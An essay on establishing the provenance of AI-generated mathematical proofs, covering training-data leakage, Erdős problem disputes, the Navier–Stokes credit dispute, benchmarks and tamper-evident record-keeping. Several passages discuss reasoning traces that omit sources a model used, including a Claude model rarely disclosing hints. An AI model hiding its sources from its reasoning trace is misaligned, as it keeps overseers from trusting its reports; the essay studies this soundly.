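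In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) traced two leaks in TypewriterLM, one about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the other about the American Civil Rights Act of 1964. Both came from volumes of long-running series that the library had catalogued under the year the series began, so filtering by catalogue date let through every later volume.

Modern software can bring in later knowledge too. Levine and colleagues found that the newest programs for reading scanned pages tend to insert modern facts, so they used older software, which makes many more spelling mistakes. Teaching a model to hold a conversation carries the same risk. Levine and colleagues used a current Claude model to grade talkie's answers, and one early version wrote in bulleted lists after this training. Luo and colleagues instead built their training answers only from words in a historical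 passage, plus a short list of common words such as "the" and "this".

To measure leakage, Luo and colleagues asked several models about 1,744 events from 1700 to 2025. The conversational version of talkie showed some knowledge of 53.3% of the events before its cut-off and 0.9% of those after it. Under a stricter standard that also required the right year, the figures were 34.5% and zero. One version of TypewriterLM showed some knowledge of 20.3% of the events before its cut-off and 0.6% of those after it. Under the stricter standard, its figures were 6.2% and 0.1%.

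These rates understate how much later text got into the training data, because the models also fail to recall most of what they were meant to learn. If TypewriterLM recalls leaked events as often as earlier ones, then 0.6% divided by 20.3% suggests that about 3% of the later events were in its data. For talkie the same calculation gives 1.7%. The true shares could be higher, since a leaked event probably appears in fewer documents, or lower, since a model can sometimes guess the answer from the wording of the question. Neither figure shows whether a page about relativity got in, so if one of these models did rediscover the theory, the first step would be to search its training data.

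Telling a current model to pretend that it knows nothing after 1911 is easier, but it may not work. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), a paper on using historical models to study human thought, notes that such instructions do not reliably remove later knowledge, especially when that knowledge is indirectly connected to the question. Blanchard's instruction to Claude has the same weakness.

### What a failure would mean

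So far no date-limited model has come close to deriving general relativity. In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) argues that we should expect this of language models in general. He divides discovery into inferring rules from many observations, deducing consequences from premises, and inventing the premises. Einstein had very few observations that called for a new theory of gravity, so he could not have inferred it from data, and premises cannot be deduced. Zahavy thinks that language models lack the ability to invent premises and would need a simulated physical world to acquire it.

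The historical models are too weak to test this. On difficult school science questions, TypewriterLM did about as well as GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019. A model that struggles with school science would fail to find general relativity whether or not Zahavy is right. Old text is scarce, and scanning errors make it much less useful. In experiments by Levine and colleagues, models trained on raw scans learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions.

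Evidence from other models is mixed. 张 describes an experiment in which Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT and colleagues trained a model on the orbits of simulated planets. The model produced a different, wrong law of gravity for each planetary system. But in May 2026 an AI system refuted an 80-year-old conjecture by Erdős, and Mullainathan called this a real conceptual advance, though one that combined ideas already in the literature.

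Date limits would be more useful for recent disputes, where the missing text is a small part of what a model needs. Luo and colleagues mention families of models with a separate cut-off for each year from 2000 to 2024 and up to 4 billion parameters. A model with a 2014 cut-off could not have read Pomerance's 2015 paper. If it thought of counting carries in random-looking digits, that would show that a model can reach the strategy behind the proof of Erdős problem #728 without the paper. Models of that size are probably not good enough at mathematics to try. If a stronger model failed, it might be because it lacked the paper or because it lacked other mathematics published since 2014.

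## Applying the tests to disputed AI proofs

Nobody seems to have retrained a frontier model to settle a dispute over a proof. People in these disputes have relied on weaker evidence, such as publication dates, resemblances between arguments, tool logs and whatever the developer chose to disclose. What this evidence can establish depends mostly on how the answer could have reached the model.

### Ten Erdős problems that others had already solved

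In October 2025 Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, posted that "GPT-5 just found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdös problems". *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check* (Olson, 2025) reports that he later deleted the post. GPT-5 had found the solutions in published papers, and the problems were "unsolved" only because Bloom's website still listed them as open.

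This case needs no memory test because we know the model retrieved the answers from published papers. That was useful work, since the website's editors and readers had missed those papers, but Weil's post described it as something else.

### What Aletheia's logs could rule out

Two months later, from 2 to 9 December 2025, Google DeepMind ran Aletheia, a mathematics agent built on Gemini Deep Think, on all 700 problems that the website then listed as open. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that 212 of Aletheia's solutions passed its own check, which it carries out in ordinary language. Mathematicians could reach a definite verdict on 200 of these. They found 137 fundamentally flawed and 63 technically correct, but only 13 of the 63 answered the question that Erdős had meant to ask. The other 50 solved a misread or misstated version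 of the problem, and that version was often trivial.

The 13 meaningful answers have different origins:

| What Aletheia produced | Erdős problems |
|---|---|
| A reference to a published solution | 333, 591, 705, 992, 1105 |
| A solution of its own, before people found an older one | 397, 659, 935, 1089 |
| The first known solution to one part of the problem | 654, 1040 |
| The first known solution to the whole problem | 652, 1051 |

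For the four problems with older solutions, Feng and colleagues searched the logs of Aletheia's reasoning to make sure that it had not taken its answer directly from the published solution. The logs are good evidence on whether Aletheia found the older paper by searching, because they should show whether it opened or named the paper. But Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the solution could also have reached Aletheia through an intermediate source or "during training", and the logs are weak evidence about that. If Aletheia disclosed remembered sources as rarely as Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed hints, a log that mentions no source would favour derivation by at most 1.3 to 1.

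Feng and colleagues use "subconscious plagiarism" to describe the danger that a model reproduces knowledge from its training without attribution. The phrase recalls subconscious copying in music law, and an English court would not find such copying proved on this evidence. Aletheia may well have trained on the older papers, but the log check does not establish that it did, or that those papers led to its answers.

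The answer to Problem #1089 is an offhand remark in a 1981 paper whose authors seem not to have known that they were answering a question of Erdős's. A search of the training data for the problem's wording would probably miss the remark. If Aletheia did draw on it, it made a connection to Erdős's question that the authors apparently had not made.

Feng and colleagues' count of apparently new solutions fell from nine to four as they consulted more experts and then published. They found no mathematical errors in the five they dropped, only problems in sorting out the literature. They dropped more than half, compared with about three in ten in the wider count of AI solutions to Erdős problems. The wider count will include many results that people have had longer to check, so a solution announced only a few days ago deserves lower starting odds of being new.

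Feng and colleagues attribute these overlaps to the choice of problems. Most of the problems were obscure rather than difficult, and their solutions were so simple that nobody would have noticed if a human had written them. They think it plausible that people had also found the remaining solutions years ago, perhaps as special cases of more general theorems, and never published them.

Feng and colleagues' strongest candidate for a derivation is the solution to #1051. They know of papers on closely related problems, but of no human argument that directly inspired the solution. It does use the classical idea of looking at the tail of an infinite series and applying a criterion due to the mathematician Kurt Mahler. The solution to #652, by contrast, follows immediately from published results.

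The original solution to #1051 also shows why a proof can be hard to trace. Five mathematicians graded it, and one rejected it because an important step relied on unspecified "standard comparison theorems". The other four thought the step was standard enough. An investigator would face a similar difficulty, since a phrase like this doesn't identify which part of the literature the model used. The team used the output of a different run in the paper and included both versions in its log of raw outputs.

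Sources can also be informal. Kevin Barreto, a co-author of the study who had given problem #728 to GPT-5.2 Pro, stresses that the model's solutions to #205, #401, #728 and #729 closely follow earlier human arguments. Three of them resemble Pomerance's work, while the one for #205 resembles a heuristic argument that Wouter van Doorn had posted in the problem's discussion thread. A search limited to journals would have missed this argument, but a model that had read the problem on Bloom's website might have read the thread too.

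### The same counterexample from two companies' models

Aletheia disproved the conjecture in problem #397 with a simple counterexample. GPT-5.2 Pro and Harmonic's Aristotle later found the same counterexample. Both results came before anyone noticed that the problem matched one on the 2012 Chinese olympiad selection test.

When two companies' models reach the same counterexample, their agreement is weak evidence that both worked it out. Both may have trained on the same olympiad solution. The counterexample may also be so simple that most people who attack the problem would find it. Since the models would probably agree whether they recalled the counterexample or worked it out, their agreement has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

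Other tests could be more informative. An evaluator could give each model the opening of the Chinese solution and see whether it reproduces the rest, using solutions to newer olympiad problems as a control. The evaluator could also change the problem so that the 2012 construction no longer works, and check whether the model still uses it.

Google's internal logs can prove that Aletheia produced its counterexample before GPT-5.2 Pro did, but Feng and colleagues gave up any claim to priority. Dated logs can show which system was first, but not whether either system depended on the 2012 test.

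### Missing credit in OpenAI's ten results

On 1 August 2026 OpenAI published ten results from Astra, which was still in development. The tokens cost about $2,000 in total, and OpenAI said in its announcement that no one had made progress on the main result for these problems in at least a decade. Mathematicians complained about two of the proofs.

One disputed proof concerns sphere packing, the problem of how tightly equal balls can fill a space, here one of 1,000 dimensions or more. Astra's proof improved the best known estimate. Steven Miller of Yeshiva University told Howlett that the proof depends on an argument from a 2016 paper he wrote with a collaborator, and that OpenAI's paper presented this argument as its own. He called the omission deliberate and systematic, and said it "points to research misconduct".

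Miller's paper had been public for ten years, so Astra could easily have trained on it. Astra may still have found the shared argument independently if anyone working on such estimates would be likely to try it. Retrieval is much more likely if the argument depends on an unusual construction or an arbitrary choice that appears only in Miller's paper. A mention of the paper in Astra's reasoning trace might help, but the lack of one wouldn't settle the question.

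The missing citation does little to show which explanation is right, and it is weak evidence of intent. Astra may have recalled the argument without its source or rediscovered it, or the people who prepared the paper may not have searched the literature well enough. Miller's complaint about credit doesn't depend on which of these happened, because mathematicians expect authors to cite earlier work that contains a key argument even if they found the argument themselves.

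Mathematicians largely agree about the published sources for the non-sofic group. In *On the existence of non-sofic groups*, a guest post on Tao's blog, Thom (2026) traces the crucial step, Proposition 2.3, to Gábor Kun's work on expander decompositions, which split a network into well-connected pieces, and a 2019 paper by Kun and Thom. Howlett lists Thom as a co-author of both earlier papers, but Thom attributes the work on decompositions to Kun. Thom considers the proposition a very clever use of a theorem from the 2019 paper, though its short proof needed no new techniques.

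Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, told Howlett that OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to credit these ideas in their paper. He blamed the company's publicity for the misleading claim that there had been no progress for a decade. Thom objected to the same claim in an email to Mark Sellke and Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI. Sellke basically agreed, and OpenAI revised the announcement.

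### Whether private chats reached the model

In his email, Thom also asked a harder question: whether his conversations with ChatGPT had been in Astra's training data or accessible to the model while it worked. He and a colleague in Dresden had spent months discussing these techniques, and possible extensions of them, with ChatGPT. Other mathematicians had put more hope in methods based on quantum games, which had already settled two famous related questions, so Thom wondered why Astra had taken his route.

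Sellke's whole answer on this point was: "Regarding your conversations with ChatGPT: that did not happen."

Thom accepts that Astra's use of the techniques is not evidence that his conversations influenced it, because the techniques were public. Another reason to discount the coincidence is that OpenAI published a successful proof. If the route through Kun and Thom's work leads to a proof more easily than the others, a model that succeeds will usually have taken it. Suppose, for illustration, that there was a 10% chance that the chats had influenced Astra, and that a successful proof would use this route 95% of the time if they had and 80% of the time if they had not. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.80, or about 1.2, so Astra's use of the route raises the probability of influence only from 10% to 12%.

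A detail that appears in the chats and in the proof but in no published paper would be much better evidence of influence. It might be an unpublished lemma, an odd choice of constant or a mistake. Thom can look for one himself, since he has both his chats and OpenAI's paper. Finding none would not rule out influence, because the model might have learned nothing from the chats except that this approach was promising.

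Thom returned to the matter in September, after OpenAI made a more careful statement about another dispute. The company denied accessing particular users' data but did not rule out training its models on such data. Thom concluded that Sellke's one-line answer might have denied only direct access, and called it "materially misleading". He wants OpenAI to disclose its basis for the denial, including the relevant privacy settings, datasets and checkpoints.

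Those records could settle part of the question, because if OpenAI finished collecting Astra's training data before Thom's conversations began, Astra cannot have learned from them. On 29 June Thom turned off the setting that allows training on his chats, but this does not affect data that OpenAI had already selected, and users cannot check that the company respects the setting. By 10 September OpenAI had not publicly responded to his posts, according to Notebookcheck's *Plainly dishonest* (2026).

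### Navier–Stokes and the drafts in Codex

The statement that changed Thom's mind came from a dispute over the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for determining whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can develop a singularity, a point where the speed grows without limit in a finite time. The official formulation lists four statements, and proving any one of them solves the problem. Statements A and B are that flows stay smooth, and C and D are that a flow can break down even though the external force is smooth. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof of C and D, with a formal version that Lean had checked.

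The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster, of New York University, and Levent Alpöge, of Anthropic, had worked on related problems for about a year. They collaborated privately and used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's programming agent Codex, into which they put all their drafts. Their main result concerned the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity, the fluid's internal friction.

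| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 August | Buckmaster and Alpöge obtain a singularity for the Euler equations with a smooth external force |
| 22 August | They finish checking it in Lean |
| 28 August | OpenAI begins training a new internal model |
| 1 September | OpenAI hears a rumour that two Millennium Prize problems have been solved, and sets its model to work on all the open ones |
| 3 September | Buckmaster contacts a mathematician at OpenAI about the rumours |
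| 5 September | OpenAI's agents complete their Navier–Stokes proof, about 88 hours after the first agents started |
| 6 September | OpenAI finishes the check in Lean and talks to Buckmaster |
| 8 September | OpenAI publishes, 12 hours after Buckmaster and Alpöge by Quanta Magazine's account |

The work of Buckmaster and Alpöge could have influenced OpenAI's proof through the rumour, through direct access to their sessions, or through training.

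OpenAI agrees that the rumour prompted its effort and turned out to be about Buckmaster and Alpöge. A competitor can learn from a rumour that a problem is now solvable, even without seeing the proof. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, compares this to computer security, where hearing that a program has an unpatched flaw may now be enough for someone with AI agents to find it. How much the rumour revealed is disputed. OpenAI reports hearing only that two of the prize problems had been solved, but Alpöge had received tips that information about the pair's progress had reached the company.

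OpenAI says it chose Navier–Stokes because of its agents' results. Besides the prize problems, it had given them some easier ones, and nearly 100 agents solved one about the Euler equations in roughly 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution as a starting point.

Buckmaster was suspicious because OpenAI's proof used an external force. He knew of almost nobody else attacking the prize problem that way, and he didn't think a model given only the problem statement would settle on it within days. But versions C and D both allow a force, and OpenAI reports that it assigned the positive and negative versions to separate groups of agents. A group that had to prove C would look for a singularity with a force without any hint from Buckmaster's drafts. The general approach was also public, and OpenAI's agents could read a stored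 copy of the internet. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had been constructing singularities with rougher forces for several years, and Buckmaster credits them with the basic idea of his own programme.

The results on the Euler equations are better evidence against plain copying. Buckmaster and Alpöge needed a smooth external force to produce a singularity, and OpenAI's agents did not. The agents' result is stronger, because a force of zero is also smooth, so they cannot have got it by repeating the pair's theorem. They could still have used some of the same ideas. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote after seeing the other work that "the approaches appear to be different". A comparison by specialists with no stake in the dispute would be stronger evidence than his statement.

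### What OpenAI's statement on user data covers

OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the pair's work before the pair released it, and says that "no specific user data was accessed" to solve the problem. It says that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products is unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it cannot rule this out.

The denial covers what happened while the agents were working. OpenAI can check this from its own systems, because reading a stored Codex session should leave a log entry. The agents' logs would not show whether the model had already been trained on something from those sessions. To find out, OpenAI would have to search its training data for the drafts, including reworded versions. Thom points out that removing the users' names would still leave their mathematics in the data.

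The type of account would be a good place to start. According to Mills, OpenAI does not train on business customers' inputs by default, and people with personal ChatGPT accounts can opt out. Willison complains that even users who know the policy cannot tell what using their data to "improve model performance" means. It might mean training on the text itself, or something much less direct.

OpenAI's new model had far more opportunity to learn from the pair's earlier drafts than from their finished argument, because its training started only 13 days after their breakthrough. To learn the finished argument, it would have had to receive very recent sessions. This could have happened at the start of training or later, since training continued and OpenAI switched its agents to a newer version during the effort. The earlier drafts contained partial results and failed attempts, which could still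 have helped the model decide what to try.

Buckmaster says he does not know whether OpenAI used the data, and he accuses nobody. He asked whether the model had access to the Codex sessions or had trained on them. OpenAI's researchers told him that the model did not look up user data, but when he asked again about training, he got no answer. He and OpenAI also disagree about who should get credit, though that dispute has no bearing on where the proof came from. Buckmaster alleged that Bubeck wanted to exclude Alpöge as an author because Alpöge works for Anthropic. Bubeck denies trying to strip anyone of credit for their own work, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*.

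The process record could help clarify the rest. The group that solved the problem had about 10,000 agents running at once, and the work on Navier–Stokes produced 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion tokens. At three words for every four tokens, a person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need more than 700 years to finish. But a program could search the record for distinctive constants or lemmas from the Codex drafts and for papers by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, then trace any match to the agent that first introduced it.

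The same record would show how much people had contributed. Buckmaster was first told that the model had been given only the problem statement, but learned during the call that a whole team had worked on the problem. OpenAI's published account describes staff using Codex to collect the most useful insights from each group of agents and pass them to other groups. According to this account, OpenAI's follow-up prompts drew on the agents' own intermediate results, so a reader could check the prompts for ideas that came from elsewhere.

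### Two teams that used the same model

Hall's *AI helped produce two proofs for the same cryptography problem* reports that in July 2026 two teams submitted proofs of the same result in quantum cryptography three hours apart. Both papers credit OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra with the core ideas. The result concerns unclonable encryption, which aims to stop someone who intercepts an encrypted message from splitting it into two copies that both become readable once the key is known. It relies on the fact that nobody can perfectly copy an unknown quantum state. Earlier schemes were either inefficient or secure only under certain assumptions. The new papers give an efficient scheme that does not need those assumptions.

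Seyoon Ragavan, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had tried the problem a couple of years before and failed. He let the model work for two hours at a time, checked its progress and redirected it where necessary. Prabhanjan Ananth and Amit Sahai, professors at two campuses of the University of California, ran the model inside a system built at Sahai's campus to help models propose and criticize solutions. Ragavan and Sahai had heard the question at the same research institute in Berkeley earlier that month.

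Neither team copied the other, so they worked independently in the sense that matters for copyright and scientific priority. The model had only just been released, and a released model's weights do not normally change between conversations, so one team's session is very unlikely to have affected the answers the other team received.

The two proofs are not independent evidence about the model. If GPT-5.6 had learned the key idea from an obscure paper, it would probably have given that idea to both teams. Both teams succeeded despite working very differently, which makes it less likely that one team's guidance was essential but provides little evidence about whether the model derived the idea.

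The teams' agreement is also less surprising because they worked on the same question, with the same new tool, and started at nearly the same time. Ananth says the current attitude is to try GPT on any open problem that someone mentions. If many researchers do that, near-simultaneous proofs will become common, and a proof's date will be weaker evidence of who had the idea.

Comparing the two constructions would be more informative. Two proofs with clearly different central ideas would suggest that the model could find several ways to solve the problem. Two nearly identical proofs could mean that it was repeating something it had learned, or that the problem has only one natural solution.

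### Problems whose answers nobody has published

These disputes are hard to settle because people asked about sources only after the model had answered. Researchers can avoid some of the difficulty by choosing problems whose answers the model is unlikely to have seen.

First Proof tests AI systems on problems from mathematicians' own research. The mathematicians have already solved each problem with a short proof that they have never published or posted online. In the second round, the organizers ran four AI systems themselves, so no outside user could guide the models towards an answer. Two or three referees, from a group of thirty experts, reviewed each of the 39 submissions without knowing who or what had written it. Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade, according to Adamczewski and Bloom.

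This design prevents a model from retrieving the contributor's own proof from the public web. The referees also assess novelty and the accuracy of citations, which a Lean check cannot do. But a different proof of the same statement may already exist in a paper that the contributor doesn't know, as happened with many Erdős problems. The Navier–Stokes dispute also suggests that a contributor who had discussed the problem with a chatbot might have made the proof available for a developer to train on. An organizer can reduce that risk by asking contributors to keep their proofs out of such tools. Once the proofs are public, the problems are no longer a clean test for later models.

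Ten problems also make for a rough measure, and Adamczewski and Bloom doubt that they are hard enough for the current systems.

### Problems that nobody has solved

FrontierMath Erdős uses 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026. Each model gets one attempt per conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, and has to prove or disprove it in Lean. The model has no internet connection, but it can consult a collection of 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier. In the first results, published in September 2026, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68. OpenAI's older GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and two versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable solved none.

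Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) explains that requiring a Lean proof adds to the difficulty. An OpenAI model's proof settling another Erdős problem, the unit distance conjecture, took 18 pages in ordinary language but 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep result that the proof relied on. A model that scores zero may therefore still have had correct ideas.

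Adamczewski and Bloom gave Astra further attempts with larger budgets and different settings. Counting these, it solved five of the conjectures, at a total cost of more than $220,000. The results of these attempts are not comparable with the benchmark scores, but they help in judging where the proofs came from, because Astra solved some problems several times.

One of them, #126, is to find how many different primes must divide at least one of the sums formed by adding two numbers from a set of n whole numbers. Erdős and Paul Turán had proved that this count grows at least as fast as log n, and Erdős wanted to know whether it must grow faster. Astra proved in all four attempts that it must. On a first reading, Adamczewski and Bloom found three distinct arguments among the proofs, with lower bounds proportional to n^(1/8), n^(1/3) and n^(1/2). A model reciting one memorized proof would probably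 give the same bound each time. The six disproofs of problem #74 also contained three distinct arguments, but the two disproofs of problem #1 were essentially the same.

Astra's proof of the Erdős–Sós conjecture, problem #548, is short enough to outline. The conjecture dates from 1962 and concerns graphs, which are sets of points (vertices) with lines (edges) between some of them. A tree is a connected graph without loops. The conjecture states that a graph with n vertices and more than (k − 2)n/2 edges contains every tree with k vertices.

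The proof counts the same thing in two ways. Take every ordering v₁, v₂, …, vₙ of the graph's vertices, and every position j for which an edge joins v₁ to vⱼ. If the graph has m edges, the number of such pairs of an ordering and a position is exactly

2m × (n − 1)!

because there are 2m ways to choose an edge and decide which end comes first, n − 1 positions for the other end, and (n − 2)! ways to arrange the remaining vertices. For any tree T with k vertices, Astra then proved by induction that the number of pairs is at most

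C(T) + (k − 2) × n!

where C(T) counts the pairs in which the vertices v₁ to vⱼ contain a copy of T rooted at v₁. If the graph contains no copy of T, then C(T) is zero. So 2m(n − 1)! is at most (k − 2)n!, and dividing both sides by 2(n − 1)! shows that m is at most (k − 2)n/2. A graph with more edges must therefore contain T.

Counting one quantity in two ways is a standard technique that every specialist in the field knows, so its use in the proof is no evidence of copying. A forgotten proof is also much less likely for this conjecture than for the obscure problems in the Aletheia study. Specialists had proved many special cases of the conjecture, and one collection of Erdős's problems lists it among the "most tantalizing" in its field. They would almost certainly have noticed a complete published proof this short.

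A model cannot have retrieved a complete published solution to an open problem, provided that the problem was correctly labeled open and the model's training ended before anyone published a solution. The model may still have retrieved the main idea, such as a crucial lemma from a paper on another subject. Someone may also have pasted an unpublished draft of a solution into a chat. The model could also have retrieved material from the stored collection of papers, but in that case the transcript of the attempt can show which papers it opened.

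This protection also weakens as the problems are solved. By 29 October 2026, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68, many of them in a large release of proofs by OpenAI that month. None of the models that Epoch AI had evaluated by then had a published knowledge cutoff later than June 2026, so their training data still contained no known solutions to the problems in Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark. For models with later cutoffs, Epoch AI plans to leave out the problems solved before the cutoff and compare all models on the rest. For a model whose training data ran to the end of October, 51 problems would remain.

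## Keeping a record that others can check

Thom and Buckmaster both asked OpenAI questions that it could answer only from its own records. Thom received a one-line denial, and Buckmaster got no answer about training. A developer that wants outsiders to believe its account has to keep the right records before a dispute begins. By the time someone complains, some records may be gone, and the developer has a motive to be selective about which of the rest it shares.

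### What to keep, and why

The record should specify the exact checkpoint, because a developer may keep training a model under the same name. OpenAI switched its agents to a newer version partway through the Navier–Stokes effort. The record should also give the date of the newest text in each stage of training, including any user conversations, so that an investigator can rule out texts that appeared too late to have been in the training data. If the developer also keeps the checkpoint, evaluators can run memory tests on the model that produced the answer instead of its successor.

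Complete prompts show how much people contributed. They include hidden instructions, attached files and every follow-up message, labeled with its author. Even a remark about which of several approaches looks promising can be a large hint. Tool logs, with the text of each page the model opened, show whether it looked up the answer during the run. The raw trace shows when an idea first appeared and allows the truncation and editing tests. The developer should also note whether training ever rewarded or penalized traces, because that affects how strong a trace without sources is as evidence.

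If a developer keeps only the successful run, nobody can tell whether the model finds the proof every time or once in 200 attempts, or whether separate attempts led to different arguments, as they did for Erdős problem #126. Outsiders also need to know how many problems were tried to tell how selective the published results are.

The developer should save a proof as the model first produced it, because tidying it for publication will remove the misprints and odd notation that could reveal copying.

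A literature search helps establish whether anyone had already published the answer. The record should give the search's date, the databases and languages it covered, and the search terms. A search limited to English would probably have missed the Chinese olympiad problem behind Erdős problem #397. The developer should run the search after the proof is finished, or on a separate system, because the results could otherwise reveal the answer to the model.

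### Making the record hard to alter

A developer can keep a record private and later prove that it has not changed since a given date. A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short string, called a hash. SHA-256, a widely used function, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Changing one comma in the file gives an unrelated hash, and there is no publicly known practical way to make a second file with the same hash. The developer publishes the hash somewhere that dates it independently, such as a public timestamping service. When the developer later releases the file, anyone can recompute the hash and compare it with the published one.

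Mathematicians can use the same method. Buckmaster and Alpöge finished checking their Euler result on 22 August. If they had published a hash of the file that day, they could later have proved that they had it six days before OpenAI began training its new model, without revealing its contents in the meantime.

With a single hash, the developer has to release the whole file before anyone can check any of it. A hash tree avoids this. For a record of four messages, m₁ to m₄, the developer calculates

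hᵢ = H(mᵢ)

root = H( H(h₁, h₂), H(h₃, h₄) )

and publishes only the root. To prove that m₃ was in the record, the developer reveals m₃, h₄ and H(h₁, h₂), from which anyone can recompute the root. Each additional hash in such a proof doubles the number of messages the tree can hold. For the 2.7 million messages in the Navier–Stokes record, 22 hashes would be enough to authenticate any one of them. The developer should attach a random string to each message before hashing it, because an outsider could otherwise guess a short message and confirm the guess.

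A hash shows that a file existed by a certain date and has not changed since, but the file may still be false or incomplete. A developer could also hash five versions of a record and later reveal the most flattering one. Publishing a hash of the problem list and prompts before the run makes this harder, since the developer does not yet know which attempts will succeed.

A hash is also useless if the developer loses the file or refuses to release it. An outside custodian, such as a university library or a research institute, can hold the full version under an agreement that specifies who may examine it and when. This works best if the software sends its logs to the custodian during the run, so that the developer cannot select from them afterwards.

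### Corroboration in patent law

American patent courts have dealt with a similar problem for more than a century. An inventor who claims to have made an invention by a certain date must corroborate the claim with evidence that does not depend solely on the inventor's own word. Courts weigh all the evidence together under a "rule of reason."

In *Hahn v. Wong* (1989), colleagues of an inventor stated that they had read and understood pages of his laboratory notebook by a certain date. The Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, held that this showed only that the pages existed by then, not that the work described on them had taken place. A published hash likewise shows only that a record existed by a certain date, not that the work it describes was done.

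Corroboration for an AI result could come from logs kept by another company, such as the search tool's provider, or from an outsider who ran the model, as the organizers of First Proof did.

The date of invention has mattered less in American patent law since 2013, when the law began giving priority to the first inventor to file. Corroboration still matters when someone alleges that an applicant took the invention from them, and these cases are closer to the disputes over AI proofs. The accuser has to prove both that they had the idea first and that it reached the applicant. Thom could prove the first from his papers and chats, but the evidence for the second is in OpenAI's files.

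### What the mathematicians asked for

According to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, the model behind the Navier–Stokes proof had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems by 21 September 2026. OpenAI had approached several mathematicians about forming an external advisory board. With OpenAI's agreement, they instead set up an independent group, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). Its nine members, who include Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer and Edward Witten, accept no payment for the work.

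AGMAI asked mathematicians how AI companies should release results and received more than 600 replies. *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics*, which it published on 29 September 2026, distinguishes papers that a responsible mathematician fully understands from papers that nobody yet understands. It recommends the usual preprints, peer review and talks for papers of the first kind.

For the latter, the group wants the company to publish the model's name, the prompts, a chain of thought (which may be a summary), the time taken and the estimated cost of each result. It strongly encourages companies to release the first outputs too. A company that releases many results at once should explain how it chose the problems and how many similarly difficult problems its models failed to solve. The papers should go into repositories that no AI company controls and that record every later change.

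AGMAI was mainly concerned with human understanding of the results, so its list for the initial release leaves out the training cut-off, the tool logs and the raw trace, which matter for finding out where a proof came from. A company could follow the whole list and still not answer Thom's question about his chats.

The group also asked more broadly that companies stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders cannot use. Doing so would help with provenance, because outsiders could run completion tests and altered versions of a problem on the model themselves.

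### What OpenAI released in October

OpenAI published 722 papers on 6 October. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that they form 372 groups and that the company had given its model about 4,000 problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that the company drew on AGMAI's advice. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, examined what came with the papers. The release met the recommendations only in part:

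| AGMAI asked for | OpenAI's release |
|---|---|
| The model's name | "Internal frontier model" |
| Prompts for each result | Prompts for ten results |
| A chain of thought for each result, at least in summary | Summaries for ten results |
| Time and cost | Estimates in terms of ChatGPT Pro use, averaging about three hours per result |
| The number of comparable problems tried without success | Statistics on the problems attempted |
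| Formal proofs where possible | Complete Lean proofs for 42% of the results |
| A repository outside any AI company's control | A GitHub repository run by OpenAI, which was exploring alternatives |
| No more testing of advanced problems on closed models | OpenAI continued, saying that it needed to evaluate its models |

Publishing the remaining prompts would have taken little space, since most results came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026). The traces would be manageable too. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that each result took 1 to 20 million tokens, compared with about 130 billion for Navier–Stokes.

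Within four days of the release, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. Repairs are normal in research mathematics, but they are another reason to keep the model's first outputs, since a repair may add an argument that the model did not supply.

The figure of about 4,000 problems helps investigators judge where the proofs came from. Suppose 2% of the problems, or about 80, had a forgotten published solution and the model retrieved every one. If each accounted for one of the 372 groups, retrieved solutions would make up 22% of the results. With the full list of problems, including the unsolved ones, investigators could search the literature for solutions to a random sample and replace the assumed 2% with an estimate. They would still need to treat famous problems separately, because those are much less likely to have a forgotten solution.

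Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, complained in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao* (2026) that nobody knew the procedure, the failure rate or anything about the training. The count of attempted problems partly addresses his complaint about the failure rate. His complaint about training still applies, and it matters more here because the model could have retrieved an idea from its training data without leaving any sign in the files OpenAI published.

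### Why a summary is not a trace

Leech and colleagues object that OpenAI "spuriously" calls its ten summaries reasoning traces. The naming is inconsistent. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of part of the release, links to a "Reasoning summary" for the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central conjecture about which problems are hard to solve even approximately, but the file is in a folder called "reasoning_traces".

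An investigator can change a step in a trace and have the model continue from there, but cannot do this with a summary, because the model did not work from one.

A summary may also leave out a source that the trace mentions. Let d again be the probability that a trace discloses a source the model used, and let k be the probability that the summary keeps the mention. The likelihood ratio for a summary that names no source is then at most

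1 / (1 − d × k)

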